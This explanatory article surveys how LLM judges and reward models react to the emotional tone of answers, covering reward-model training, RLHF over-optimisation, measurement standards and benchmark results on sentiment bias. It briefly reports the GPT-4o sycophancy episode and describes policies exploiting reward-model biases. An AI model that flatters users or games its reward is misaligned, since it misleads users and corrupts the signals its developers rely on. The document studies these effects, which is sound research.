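# Valence and negativity biases in LLM judges and reward models

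## How language models grade text

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Developers built these programs to write, but increasingly use them to grade as well. One model produces an answer, and another scores it or picks the better of two. These grades help determine which chatbot ranks highest and, with larger consequences, which habits a new model acquires in training. Researchers who study valence and negativity biases in graders ask whether the emotional tone of an answer changes its grade, in which direction, and whether people grading the same answer react in the same way.

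Valence is how positive or negative a word, tone or message is. Psychologists often measure it by asking people to rate words from 1 to 9. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024) draws on ratings in which "happiness" and "vacation" score 8.5 and "rapist" scores 1.3.

Tone is the emotional manner of an answer, as distinct from its content. If a user asks for the sum of 17 and 25, a neutral answer would be "17 + 25 = 42." A cheerful answer might be "Great question! It's 42, and you're doing brilliantly!" and an angry one might be "It's 42. A child could have told you that, so stop wasting my time." All three give the same sum. Content can also have a valence that the tone lacks. For example, "the tumour has spread" is very negative no matter how calmly a doctor says it.

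Manner and content are harder to separate outside arithmetic. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) contrasts two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply tells the person to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The warm reply acknowledges the stress and adds advice that the blunt reply lacks, which is to pick the one or two points the audience should remember. A grader that scores the warm reply higher may be responding to the sympathy, the extra advice, or both.

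### LLM judges

Many chatbot requests, such as one for a travel blog post about Hawaii, have no answer key, and paying people to compare the responses is slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) examined using a large language model (LLM) as the judge instead. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score an answer or choose the better of two. The model itself doesn't need to be changed, because the prompt contains the whole set-up.

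That prompt typically opens with instructions on how to judge, continues with the user's question and one or two answers, and specifies the form of the verdict. The judge then writes a short explanation followed by a code for "A is better", "B is better" or "tie", and ordinary software extracts the code. The prompt that Zheng's team used for comparing two answers tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. Neither list includes tone, so the instructions don't settle whether the cheerful 42 should beat the plain one. If a judge does favor one, the preference probably comes from the model's own training.

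Besides comparing two answers, a language model judge can give a score (commonly out of 3, 5, 10 or 100), answer a yes-or-no question such as whether an article supports a sentence, or select from a longer list of options (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*). A judge can also grade against a reference solution, which helps with mathematics.

When a judge compares answers in pairs, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, so ten chatbots make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Scoring each answer alone avoids this, but Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores can miss subtle differences and are likely to shift more than comparisons do if the judge model changes.

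Gu's team write the general scheme as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the text under evaluation, C is the context (mostly the prompt template), ⊕ joins the two, P is the language model and E is the output. This loose notation shows that the answer enters the calculation as a single string, with no separate inputs for its content and its tone. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield different verdicts. Lambert mentions that people commonly reduce this variation by setting the sampling "temperature", which controls the amount of randomness, to zero.

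Zheng's team compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with about 3,000 votes from experts and 3,000 from visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. GPT-4 agreed with the human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. This result did much to make LLM judges accepted, but it is weak evidence about the effect of tone, because an agreement rate counts disagreements without showing whether they are random or all lean one way. The same study found judges that favoured longer answers or whichever answer came first.

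### Reward models

A reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and returns only one number, the reward, with no written explanation. The reward serves as the training signal for another model.

Engineers build a reward model from an ordinary language model, whose final layer converts the model's internal state into probabilities for the next word. They replace that layer with a small component, usually called a head, that converts the same internal state into a single number. The number has no meaning until the model is trained on preference data, which consists of prompts with two or more answers that people have ranked.

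*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the classic method for training a reward model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked sets of four to nine model-written answers to the same prompt. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine gives 36. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the preferences that the reward model was trained to imitate were noisy.

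To turn rankings into numbers, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of both. If the strength of an answer is the exponential of its reward r, this becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time, since the exponential of −1 is about 0.37 and 1 divided by 1.37 is 0.73. The prediction is 50% when the rewards are equal and 88% when A's is 2 higher. Adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing, because the formula uses only the gap between them. A reward of, say, 3.5 therefore has no meaning unless it is compared with another reward from the same model.

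Training adjusts the model to give the higher number to the answer people preferred. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the human choice. The penalty is 0.31 when the model scores the preferred answer 1 point above the other, and 1.31 when it scores it 1 point below. Reducing these penalties over tens of thousands of pairs brings the rewards closer to the human rankings.

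The data record which answer people chose, but not why. If the contractors somewhat preferred friendly answers, whether because friendliness helped or because it was merely pleasant, the model can lower its penalty by scoring friendly answers slightly higher on every prompt. A bonus of 0.2 would raise the predicted chance that people choose the friendlier of two otherwise equal answers from 50% to 55%.

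Typed decision models (TDMs) grade a text by taking it with a question and a list of allowed options, then returning a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. In the worked example of *GLiDE* (2026), the desired output for a customer's damaged parcel is 0.64 for a refund, 0.21 for a replacement, 0.11 for escalation and 0.04 for asking for more information. TypeSafe released a commercial TDM called Jev on 15 September 2026, and *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) found that within days researchers were trying such models as cheap judges that pass difficult cases on to a stronger judge.

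### Where the grades go

Some grades are used only to inform people. Benchmarks such as MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard ask many chatbots a fixed set of questions and use an LLM judge to grade the replies, and leaderboards rank the results. A developer may use the rankings to choose a different product, but the grades don't change the chatbots' answers.

Developers also use grades to choose training data. In data filtering, a grader scores candidate training texts and the developer discards those with low scores. In a related method called rejection sampling, a model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the developer trains the first model further on the chosen answers.

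Grading shapes a language model most directly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert breaks into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to human preferences they have collected, and then optimise the language model against that reward model. In the last step, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats with new answers, often for thousands of rounds or more. Many developers now use verdicts from LLM judges in place of human ones to create the preference data.

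A small constant preference does limited damage to a ranking. Suppose a grader adds 0.2 to the score of every cheerful answer. If all the chatbots are equally cheerful, the bonus cancels out. If only one chatbot is cheerful, it wins 55% of the comparisons that should have been even and may climb a place or two.

Training a model against the same grader compounds the bias. Among the model's answers to a given prompt, the cheerful ones score slightly higher on average, so the algorithm makes them slightly more common. The next round starts from this more cheerful model and pushes it further in the same direction. Cheerfulness is also easier to learn than quality, because it raises the score on every prompt, while what makes an answer better varies from prompt to prompt.

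Developers do have a brake. They usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so that the quantity under optimisation is

reward − λ × (distance from the original model)

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best achievable result has a simple form: the probability of each answer is its original probability multiplied by exp(reward/λ), rescaled so that everything sums to one. Now let one answer in ten be cheerful at the start, and let the 0.2 bonus be the only difference in reward. With λ at 0.1, training to the optimum raises the cheerful share from 10% to about 45%. With λ at 0.05 it rises to about 86%. Actual training runs stop short of the optimum and tone is never the only thing that varies, so these figures are an illustration and not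 a forecast. Still, the bonus is the same one that moved a head-to-head comparison by five percentage points.

Lambert describes reinforcement learning as an optimiser strong enough to extract every available gain in reward, including gains unrelated to what the developers wanted. This is usually called over-optimisation, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Bai and colleagues showed the effect in a 2022 experiment, which Lambert reproduces. They split a set of human preferences in half, fitted a separate reward model to each half, and trained a language model against only one of them. The language model's scores from both reward models rose at first, but after roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on the reward model used for training no longer carried over to the other.

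Emotional tone has been part of at least one well-known failure. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. When one user reported feeling like both "god" and a "prophet", the model responded with admiration. Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when they give too much weight to support and confidence and too little to accuracy. This explanation is plausible, but the episode alone does not establish how much of the problem came from a reward model giving warm responses higher scores.

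### Negativity bias and the Pollyanna hypothesis

Language models learn from human writing, so human psychology is a reasonable basis for guessing which way a grader might lean. It describes two tendencies, which suggest opposite biases.

Negativity bias is the tendency of people and other animals to give more weight to bad things than to equally large good ones. *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion* (Rozin and Royzman, 2001) gives the example that brief contact with a cockroach ruins a delicious meal, while no delicacy can make a plate of cockroaches appetising.

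In 1969, the psychologists Boucher and Osgood proposed the Pollyanna hypothesis, that people everywhere use positive words more often, in greater variety and more readily than negative ones. In *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014) tested this by paying native speakers of ten languages to rate about 100,000 common words from 1 to 9. The median rating was above the neutral 5 in all 24 of their text collections.

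*Positivity of the English language* (2011) points out that positive words can be more common even if negative things affect people more strongly. A grader trained on human text could therefore be biased in either direction. It could favor positive answers because they resemble most of its training text, or it could penalize a single harsh phrase more than it rewards a kind one.

Language models do not reliably copy the human pattern. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked nine chat models to rate how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. People typically rate equal gains and losses about equally strongly in this task, but give losses more weight when making choices. Eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put the larger gains at the top of the scale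 and losses of the same size only about halfway to the bottom. When two of the models rated all the outcomes together in one prompt, one rated gains and losses equally strongly and the other rated losses slightly more strongly. Rating imaginary winnings is very different from grading an essay, but the results are a reason to test graders directly instead of assuming a human-like negativity bias, and to test them both on single answers and on answers side by side.

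## When a preference for tone counts as a bias

If a grader scores the angry "It's 42" lower than the plain one, the lower score may be a fault in the grader, or it may be what most users would want. To decide, we need to separate the grader's reaction to tone from its other reasons for giving low scores, and then choose a standard for the grader.

### Four effects that look alike

A shop accepts returns within 30 days, and its chatbot tells customers whether they can still return their shoes. A developer asks five graders to score the chatbot's answers for accuracy, out of 10. The scores in this example are invented.

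| Answer | Sound grader | Reacts to tone | Reacts to unwelcome content | Harsh | Agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20: "Yes, you're within the 30 days." | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Day 20: "Yes. It's on the receipt, if you can read." | 8 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Day 40: "No, the limit is 30 days." | 8 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Day 40: "Yes, you can still return them." | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

Each faulty grader has only one problem. The one that reacts to tone marks down an accurate reply for being rude, while the one that reacts to unwelcome content marks down a correct answer of "no" even when it is calm. People do something similar. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users respond when chatbots decline requests, found that users reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance.

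A grader who takes two points off every answer still ranks the answers correctly, so rankings can't reveal this kind of severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found that judges whose essay scores correlated about equally well with human scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Severity matters when there is a pass mark, but it has no meaning for a Bradley–Terry reward model, where only the gaps between rewards count.

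An agreeable judge accepts wrong work. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check feedback on students' faulty Python programs. Most of the models accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy hid the problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been right about 92.5% of the time.

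Agreeableness resembles leniency, but a grader can accept wrong answers without passing too many answers overall. Jain's team write the share of answers that a judge accepts as

share accepted = g × v⁺ + (1 − g) × (1 − v⁻)

where g is the share that are really valid, v⁺ is the judge's success rate on valid answers and v⁻ its success rate on invalid ones. Take 60 answers, 50 of them valid, and a judge with v⁺ = 0.9 and v⁻ = 0.5. It accepts 45 valid answers and 5 invalid ones. The total of 50 is exactly right, although half of the wrong answers got through. If only 10 of the 60 were valid, the same judge would accept 34. As *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out, such errors inflate the pass rate when most answers are wrong and deflate it when most are right.

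### Three standards

Under the invariance standard, a verdict shouldn't change if only the tone changes. The idea comes from software testing, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) applied it to language programs. A tester makes an edit that should leave the right label alone, such as replacing a place name in a text whose sentiment the program classifies, and counts a changed prediction as a failure. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, write the ideal for graders as a formula, which for two answers becomes

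verdict = f(Q₁, Q₂)

where Q₁ and Q₂ are how well each answer performs the task. In practice the verdict is f(Q₁, Q₂, Z₁, Z₂, C), where the Zs are irrelevant attributes of the answers and C is the context of the judgement. A grader is biased if changing Z or C systematically changes its verdicts while the Qs stay fixed.

This assumes that tone belongs in Z. Zhou's team put it there, which is plainly right for their example, where one response compares two decimals correctly in a gloomy tone and the other gets the comparison wrong in a delighted one. But Q depends on what the user asked for, and some requests call for a particular tone. We can't determine from the formula which requests do.

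A different test requires the grader to react to tone exactly as strongly as people do. The argument is that graders stand in for people, so a grader that ignored rudeness would be faulty if users minded it.

One difficulty is that people react differently to the same answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several raters had compared the same pairs of answers. Raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Most of the disagreement came from vague requests or differing tastes in things like length and format, and comparatively little came from raters' mistakes. Reward models trained on the majority's choices still favoured one answer about as decisively on divided pairs as on pairs where raters agreed.

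Human raters can share a bias. If they reward flattery, a judge that copies them will score well on agreement with human preferences. High overall agreement can also hide the judge's own biases, so *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) advises choosing a judge according to which biases are acceptable for the intended use.

Under the correctness standard, the better answer should win. This assumes that one answer is better for reasons other than tone, as in arithmetic or code. A preference for cheerful answers is then harmless unless it makes a worse answer win. A grader can also fail the standard without being biased. For example, if it accepts 7 as the square root of 36, it has made what Zhou and colleagues call a judgement error.

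Many tasks have no such ranking. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, give the example of rating whether an explanation would help a lay reader, where tone may be part of what helps. A grader can also pick the better answer for the wrong reason. When they added invented citations to the worse of two answers, the accuracy of the median typed decision model rose from 66% to 81%, but it fell to 41% when the citations were on the better answer. The models mostly chose the answer without citations. A grader biased against gloomy answers would likewise look accurate in a test where only the worse answers were gloomy.

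A reward model that is accurate on ordinary answers can still be swayed by irrelevant cues. Zhou and colleagues compared two reward models that each picked the better answer about 83% of the time. After edits that added irrelevant cues, including emotional tone, length and claimed identity, one model reversed 11% of its correct verdicts and the other reversed 23%.

The standards can conflict over the same grader. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) collected three human votes on each of a set of answer pairs that differed mainly in whether they used list formatting. The models they tested preferred the list about 90% of the time, which clearly fails the invariance standard. But people liked the lists too, and the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs, a fairly good result by the agreement standard.

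### Hard cases

A user who describes his haircut and writes "roast me" wants an insult. Replacing the insult with a compliment changes the tone and ruins the answer, so a judge should score it lower. The directional expectation test in *Beyond Accuracy* suits this case better than an invariance test, because it checks whether the output changes in a direction the tester chose beforehand. How cruel the joke should be is a matter of taste, and human voters would probably disagree.

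A user who asks for a note to a colleague whose father has died may not mention tone. Two drafts could contain the same facts, one sombre and the other breezy. A narrow check for correctness would find no fault with the breezy draft, because nothing in it is false, but nearly every reader would. Using agreement with people as the standard therefore gives the right result here.

A user's preference is a less reliable guide for a medical warning. Suppose a user reports chest pain spreading down the left arm. One answer is "This could be a heart attack. Call an ambulance now." Another says it's probably nothing serious but a check-up might be wise. A frightened person may well prefer the second, which could be fatal. The answers also differ in more than tone, since the softer one leaves out the urgency and the instruction to call an ambulance. A fairer test would compare the blunt answer with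 "I'm sorry, this must be frightening. Please call an ambulance now, because this could be a heart attack." A grader could reasonably prefer either.

If the question is 17 + 25, a judge should prefer "It's 42, genius" to a polite "It's 43". A judge invariant to tone would also rate the sarcastic answer equal to a polite "It's 42", whereas most people would presumably choose the polite one. Whether that preference counts as a bias depends on the size of the penalty for sarcasm. Suppose a reward model gives 3 points for the right sum and takes off 0.5 for sarcasm. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the sarcastic 42 then has a 92% chance of beating the polite 43, and the polite 42 has a 62% chance of beating the sarcastic one. Few people would object to either figure. If the penalty were 4 points, the sarcastic 42 would have only a 27% chance of beating the wrong answer.

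These cases suggest putting correctness first wherever an answer can be wrong, then using agreement to judge the remaining preferences. Invariance suits tasks where tone is irrelevant, such as checking arithmetic.

### Measuring a preference with pairs

Researchers measure these reactions with counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer that should differ in a single feature. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define a reward model's bias strength as the mean reward difference:

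bias strength = mean of (reward with the feature − reward without it)

An LLM judge that only compares answers gives no rewards, so the measure of its preference is the mean win share of the version with the feature. Each pair scores 1 if the judge prefers that version, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it prefers the other. A mean of 0.5 shows no overall preference.

Bharadwaj and colleagues use two other measures, both over N pairs:

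skew = (pairs in which the grader prefers the version with the feature) / N

miscalibration rate = (pairs in which the grader's choice differs from the human majority's) / N

Here are ten invented pairs, each with a cheerful and a plain version of the same answer.

| Pair | Cheerful reward minus plain reward | Reward model's choice | LLM judge's choice | Human majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | cheerful | cheerful | cheerful |
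| 2 | +0.3 | cheerful | cheerful | cheerful |
| 3 | +0.6 | cheerful | tie | plain |
| 4 | +0.2 | cheerful | cheerful | cheerful |
| 5 | −0.5 | plain | tie | cheerful |
| 6 | +0.5 | cheerful | cheerful | cheerful |
| 7 | −2.4 | plain | plain | plain |
| 8 | +0.3 | cheerful | cheerful | plain |
| 9 | −0.9 | plain | plain | plain |
| 10 | −0.5 | plain | plain | cheerful |

The reward model's score differences add up to −2.0 over ten pairs, so its bias strength is −0.2, which suggests a mild bias against cheerfulness. But it scored the cheerful version higher in six pairs, a skew of 60%. The two measures conflict because of the large penalty in pair 7, which was appropriate if the pair was a condolence note. Without pair 7, the mean difference is +0.04. The judge's mean win share is 0.6, from five wins and two ties.

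People also chose the cheerful version in six pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that a grader's skew should match the human skew, even when that isn't 50%. The reward model's skew does match, but it disagreed with the majority on pairs 3, 5, 8 and 10, so its miscalibration rate is 40%. It wrongly chose the cheerful version as often as it wrongly rejected it, so the mistakes cancelled out in the skew. The real reward models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study showed the same pattern on flattery, with a skew similar to people's but a miscalibration rate of about 40%.

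Ten pairs are far too few for a real test, since an observed skew of 60% would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Reward differences can't be compared directly between reward models, because each has its own scale.

Wang and colleagues count a preference as a bias only if the reward model favours the feature and a strong LLM judge disfavours it. This is the agreement standard with a model in place of the voters, so it misses any tone that both models wrongly favour. They also found that preferences vary with the request. One leading reward model favoured lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mix of prompts. If preferences for tone vary in the same way, an average over all prompts would hide the variation.

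None of these figures is very informative if the two versions also differ in ways other than tone. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked a language model to rewrite a badly typed film review so that it no longer began with a vowel. The model also corrected the typos, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that the opening vowel lowered the reward by 2 points. *RATE* instead has the model rewrite the review a second time and compares the two rewrites. When the model restored the opening vowel, the spelling stayed correct and the reward stayed at −5.6, so the vowel had no effect.

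Rewriting twice removes only the side effects that occur in both directions. If a model lengthens answers when it makes them cheerful and shortens them when it makes them angry, the pair still differs in length. Rewriting can also change the content. One review in *RATE* went from calling a film the worst to calling it the best, while still giving it "a 2 instead of a 1". Lukassen and colleagues have a related worry that their emotional rewrites may have made answers less clear, because clarity and coherence separated the better answers from the worse.

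### A label that passes for negativity

The wording of the options can also create an apparent preference. *Your LLM Judge may be biased* describes a test of Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023. Researchers showed it 10,000 snippets of film reviews, half of them positive, and asked whether each was "(A) Negative" or "(B) Positive". It classified 100% of the positive snippets correctly but only 15% of the negative ones, which looked like a bias towards positive verdicts.

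The researchers then switched the labels to "(A) Positive" and "(B) Negative", and the model tended to answer "Negative". Anyone who had run only this version would have reported a negativity bias. To check whether the model preferred whichever option came last, the researchers listed (B) above (A), and it still preferred (B).

When the options were relabelled "(P) Positive" and "(N) Negative", the model classified 75% of the positive snippets and 96% of the negative ones correctly. Overall accuracy rose from 57.5% to 85.5%, but the model still called about 60% of a balanced set negative. The experiment can't show whether this reflects a bias toward negative judgments or toward the letter N. The post recommends varying the labels and their order so that these label preferences average out.

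Answer order affects newer LLM judges much less. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping two answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for the five LLM judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 for two older ones. All eight typed decision models were still biased by order, with up to 24 in 100 verdicts changing beyond chance. Swapping the answers changes their labels as well as their positions, so the test doesn't show which of the two causes the bias.

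## Answers rewritten in another tone: how LLM judges react

A researcher can test whether an LLM judge reacts to tone by asking it to choose between two answers, rewriting one in an angry or cheerful tone, and asking it to choose again. Ye, Wang and colleagues ran this test on six judges in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), and Lukassen and colleagues repeated it in October 2026 with the same rewrites and newer judges. In both studies, an emotional tone often made judges change their choice. Cheerfulness did so less often than sadness, fear or anger.

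### CALM, the 2024 benchmark

Ye and colleagues built CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases), a benchmark that covers twelve biases, including one for tone that they call "sentiment bias". To test for it, they took questions from two collections of maths problems and one of school science questions, and had GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, write two answers to each. Both answers had to be correct and complete, but the worse one had to lack the clarity and coherence of the better one.

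In one question, a book costs $4, a magazine costs half as much, and a pen costs $1 less than the magazine. The better answer works out the prices of the magazine and the pen in three plain sentences. The worse one reaches the same result in slang and ends with "the pen's a dollar, dude".

GPT-4-Turbo then rewrote the answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, with instructions to keep the content, length and conclusion. For a question about the price of two cars, the angry version of the better answer begins "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" and still gives the right total of $160.

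When the judges received an identical prompt twice, each repeated at least 97% of its verdicts. When the answers were rewritten in another tone, the judges kept only 65% to 80% of their verdicts. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), the weakest of the six judges, was the most stable. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept 65% to 70%.

Those percentages are averages over eight versions of each question, since either answer could be rewritten in any of the four tones. The results depended heavily on which answer was rewritten. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept about 97% of its verdicts when it was the worse answer, but only about 35% when it was the better one.

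Ye and colleagues concluded that judges tend to prefer text without emotional elements. When the better answer was rewritten in an emotional tone, the six judges on average kept 72% of their verdicts if the tone was cheerful, 36% if it was sad or angry, and 34% if it was fearful. The gap between cheerfulness and the other three tones is much more reliable than the order among those three, since fear had the largest effect only by a small margin, and anger had a larger effect than fear on GPT-4o.

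The study links the result to the affect heuristic, the human habit of relying on feelings to make judgements. This link is speculative and doesn't fit the result very well, because a grader guided by pleasant feelings should have favoured the cheerful answers, but these lost verdicts too.

In one example, the question was whether the word "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page that runs from "lever" to "litter". Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, first preferred a formal answer to a jokey one. After GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the formal answer in an angry tone, Claude still called it more direct and technically precise, but chose the jokey one because the confrontational tone might put some users off. Many people would agree with that choice. Both answers correctly say no, but the formal one explains that "laughter" comes after "litter" in the alphabet, when it comes before "lever", so GPT-4-Turbo's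 "better" answers evidently weren't always sound. Neither of Claude's verdicts mentions the error.

### Where the idea came from and how others describe it

Ye and colleagues cite a 2023 symposium paper by Alice Li and Luanne Sinnamon for the idea that judges may prefer certain tones. Its title, *Examining query sentiment bias effects on search results in large language models*, refers to the effect of a user's query sentiment on search results, not to grading. Their later study, *Generative AI Search Engines as Arbiters of Public Knowledge* (2024), is also about search. Li and Sinnamon analysed the sentiment of responses to 48 real queries, collected from ChatGPT, Bing Chat and Perplexity over a week. The 2023 citation therefore adds little to CALM's own evidence about judges.

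Later descriptions of sentiment bias disagree about its direction. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey that cites CALM on several biases, defines it as a tendency to favour tones such as cheerful or neutral over negative or fearful ones. This is close to CALM's result, except that it groups cheerful with neutral. Gu and colleagues, citing CALM and one other work, write that judges may favour cheerful, sad, angry and fearful answers, but CALM's judges marked down all four tones.

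*BiasScope* (2026) lists sentiment bias among its initial set of known biases and describes judges as undervaluing emotionally neutral answers, the reverse of what CALM measured. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) warns that a judge might mistake polite or emotional wording for quality. CALM did not test politeness, so the warning may well hold there, but CALM's figures for emotional wording point in the opposite direction.

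### Separating the effect of tone from chance

A judge may change its verdict because the tone changed, or simply because someone asked it again. Lukassen and colleagues separate the two with three measures:

robustness rate = share of verdicts that stay the same after the tone changes

consistency rate = share of verdicts that stay the same when the identical prompt goes out again

excess = consistency rate − robustness rate

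CALM reported the first two but did not subtract one from the other. The excess is the share of verdicts that changed because of the tone rather than by chance.

Lukassen's team work through an example. A judge has a consistency rate of 0.90, so chance changes 10 of its verdicts in 100. A cue such as an angry tone would by itself change 20. Because there are only two possible verdicts, a verdict that changes twice ends up where it started. If the tone and chance act independently, 100 prompts divide like this:

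| Tone changes the verdict | Chance changes the verdict | Prompts | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 72 | Same as before |
| Yes | No | 18 | Different |
| No | Yes | 8 | Different |
| Yes | Yes | 2 | Same as before |

We would see 26 changed verdicts, which makes the robustness rate 0.74 and the excess 0.90 − 0.74 = 0.16. The true effect of the tone was 0.20, so the excess is a little too low. If q is the true effect, then under the same assumption

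excess = q × (2 × consistency rate − 1)

and here 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16.

The assumption of independence may well be wrong, since chance and tone could both mostly affect close calls. Let q be the share of verdicts that tone changes, r the share that chance changes, and s the share that both change. The judge's verdict then differs on q + r − 2s of the prompts. Subtracting r leaves an excess of q − 2s, which can't be larger than q. The excess may therefore understate a bias but doesn't exaggerate it, provided that chance changes verdicts as often on rewritten prompts as on repeated ones.

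The correction is small for tone because the 2026 judges repeated at least 97% of their verdicts on these questions. The largest adjustment would raise one judge's excess from 35 to about 37 per 100. The correction matters more when comparing different kinds of grader. Across eleven of the study's tests, the median typed decision model (TDM) had a higher robustness rate than the median 2026 LLM judge in eight, but a lower excess in only three. Most TDMs almost never change a verdict by chance, which makes them look robust.

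A few changed verdicts can be statistically significant without mattering much, so Lukassen and colleagues claim a bias only if the whole 95% interval for the excess lies above 5 per 100. They calculate the interval by resampling questions instead of prompts, because eight versions of one maths problem are not independent evidence.

### LLM judges in 2026

The new test used 150 questions, 50 from each of CALM's three sources. CALM's paper lists 500 questions for this bias, but its public files contain emotional rewrites for only these 150. Applying four tones to either answer produced 1,193 prompts. The better answer always comes first in CALM's files, so a judge that favoured the first answer would have looked accurate. Lukassen's team put the better answer first in half of the questions.

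Five of the judges were models from 2026, and two, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, were still available from the original study. All received CALM's instructions, which list the same six criteria as the prompt from Zheng's team and also don't mention tone.

In the table, accuracy is the percentage of verdicts for the better answer.

| Judge | Excess per 100 | Accuracy on the originals | Accuracy, tone on worse answer | Accuracy, tone on better answer |
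|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 17 | 87 | 82 | 71 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 30 | 99 | 99 | 38 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38 | 94 | 98 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29 | 97 | 98 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 31 | 98 | 99 | 38 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35 | 97 | 99 | 27 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35 | 99 | 99 | 30 |

The median 2026 judge's accuracy fell from 97% to 30% when the better answer was rewritten in another tone. Random guessing would score 50%, so after the rewrite the judge usually chose the worse answer.

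The two older judges scored much as they had in 2024. GPT-4o's robustness rate was 0.69, against 0.70 in CALM, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's was 0.81, against 0.80. This agreement is reassuring because Lukassen and colleagues had changed the order of the answers and reduced the randomness. But both studies used the same rewrites, so the comparison doesn't test those.

Newer models are no more stable. The excess of the five 2026 judges ranges from 29 to 38, and GPT-4o's is 30. GPT-3.5 Turbo has the lowest excess, but its stability is a weak reason to prefer it because it was also the least accurate judge on the original answers.

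By contrast, the bias towards one position, which was strong in both 2024 judges, has almost disappeared. The study doesn't explain why only this bias faded. A plausible reason is that an answer's position is unrelated to its quality, so developers can train the preference away without losing anything. Tone sometimes matters to users, and a judge that has learned to penalise rudeness in a chatbot's replies may also penalise it in a maths solution.

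The newer judges are also stricter about padding. When the better answer contained redundant text, they changed 10 to 19 verdicts per 100 beyond chance, mostly against that answer, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had favoured padded answers. They reacted less to an irrelevant note saying that one assistant loved pasta, which changed at most 7 verdicts per 100. The reaction to tone may be part of a broader preference for plain, concise answers.

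The next table gives the median robustness rate for each tone when the better answer was rewritten in that tone. The first column comes from Ye and colleagues, and the other two from Lukassen and colleagues.

| Tone | Six LLM judges of 2024 | Five LLM judges of 2026 | Eight TDMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Sad | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Fearful | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Angry | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

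Angry rewrites changed the most verdicts among the 2026 judges, which each kept only 9% to 23% of their original verdicts. Even a cheerful rewrite changed 44% of the median judge's verdicts. The lower figures for 2026 may mean that judges have become more sensitive to tone, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different settings and possibly different numbers of questions.

### Why it matters which answer carries the tone

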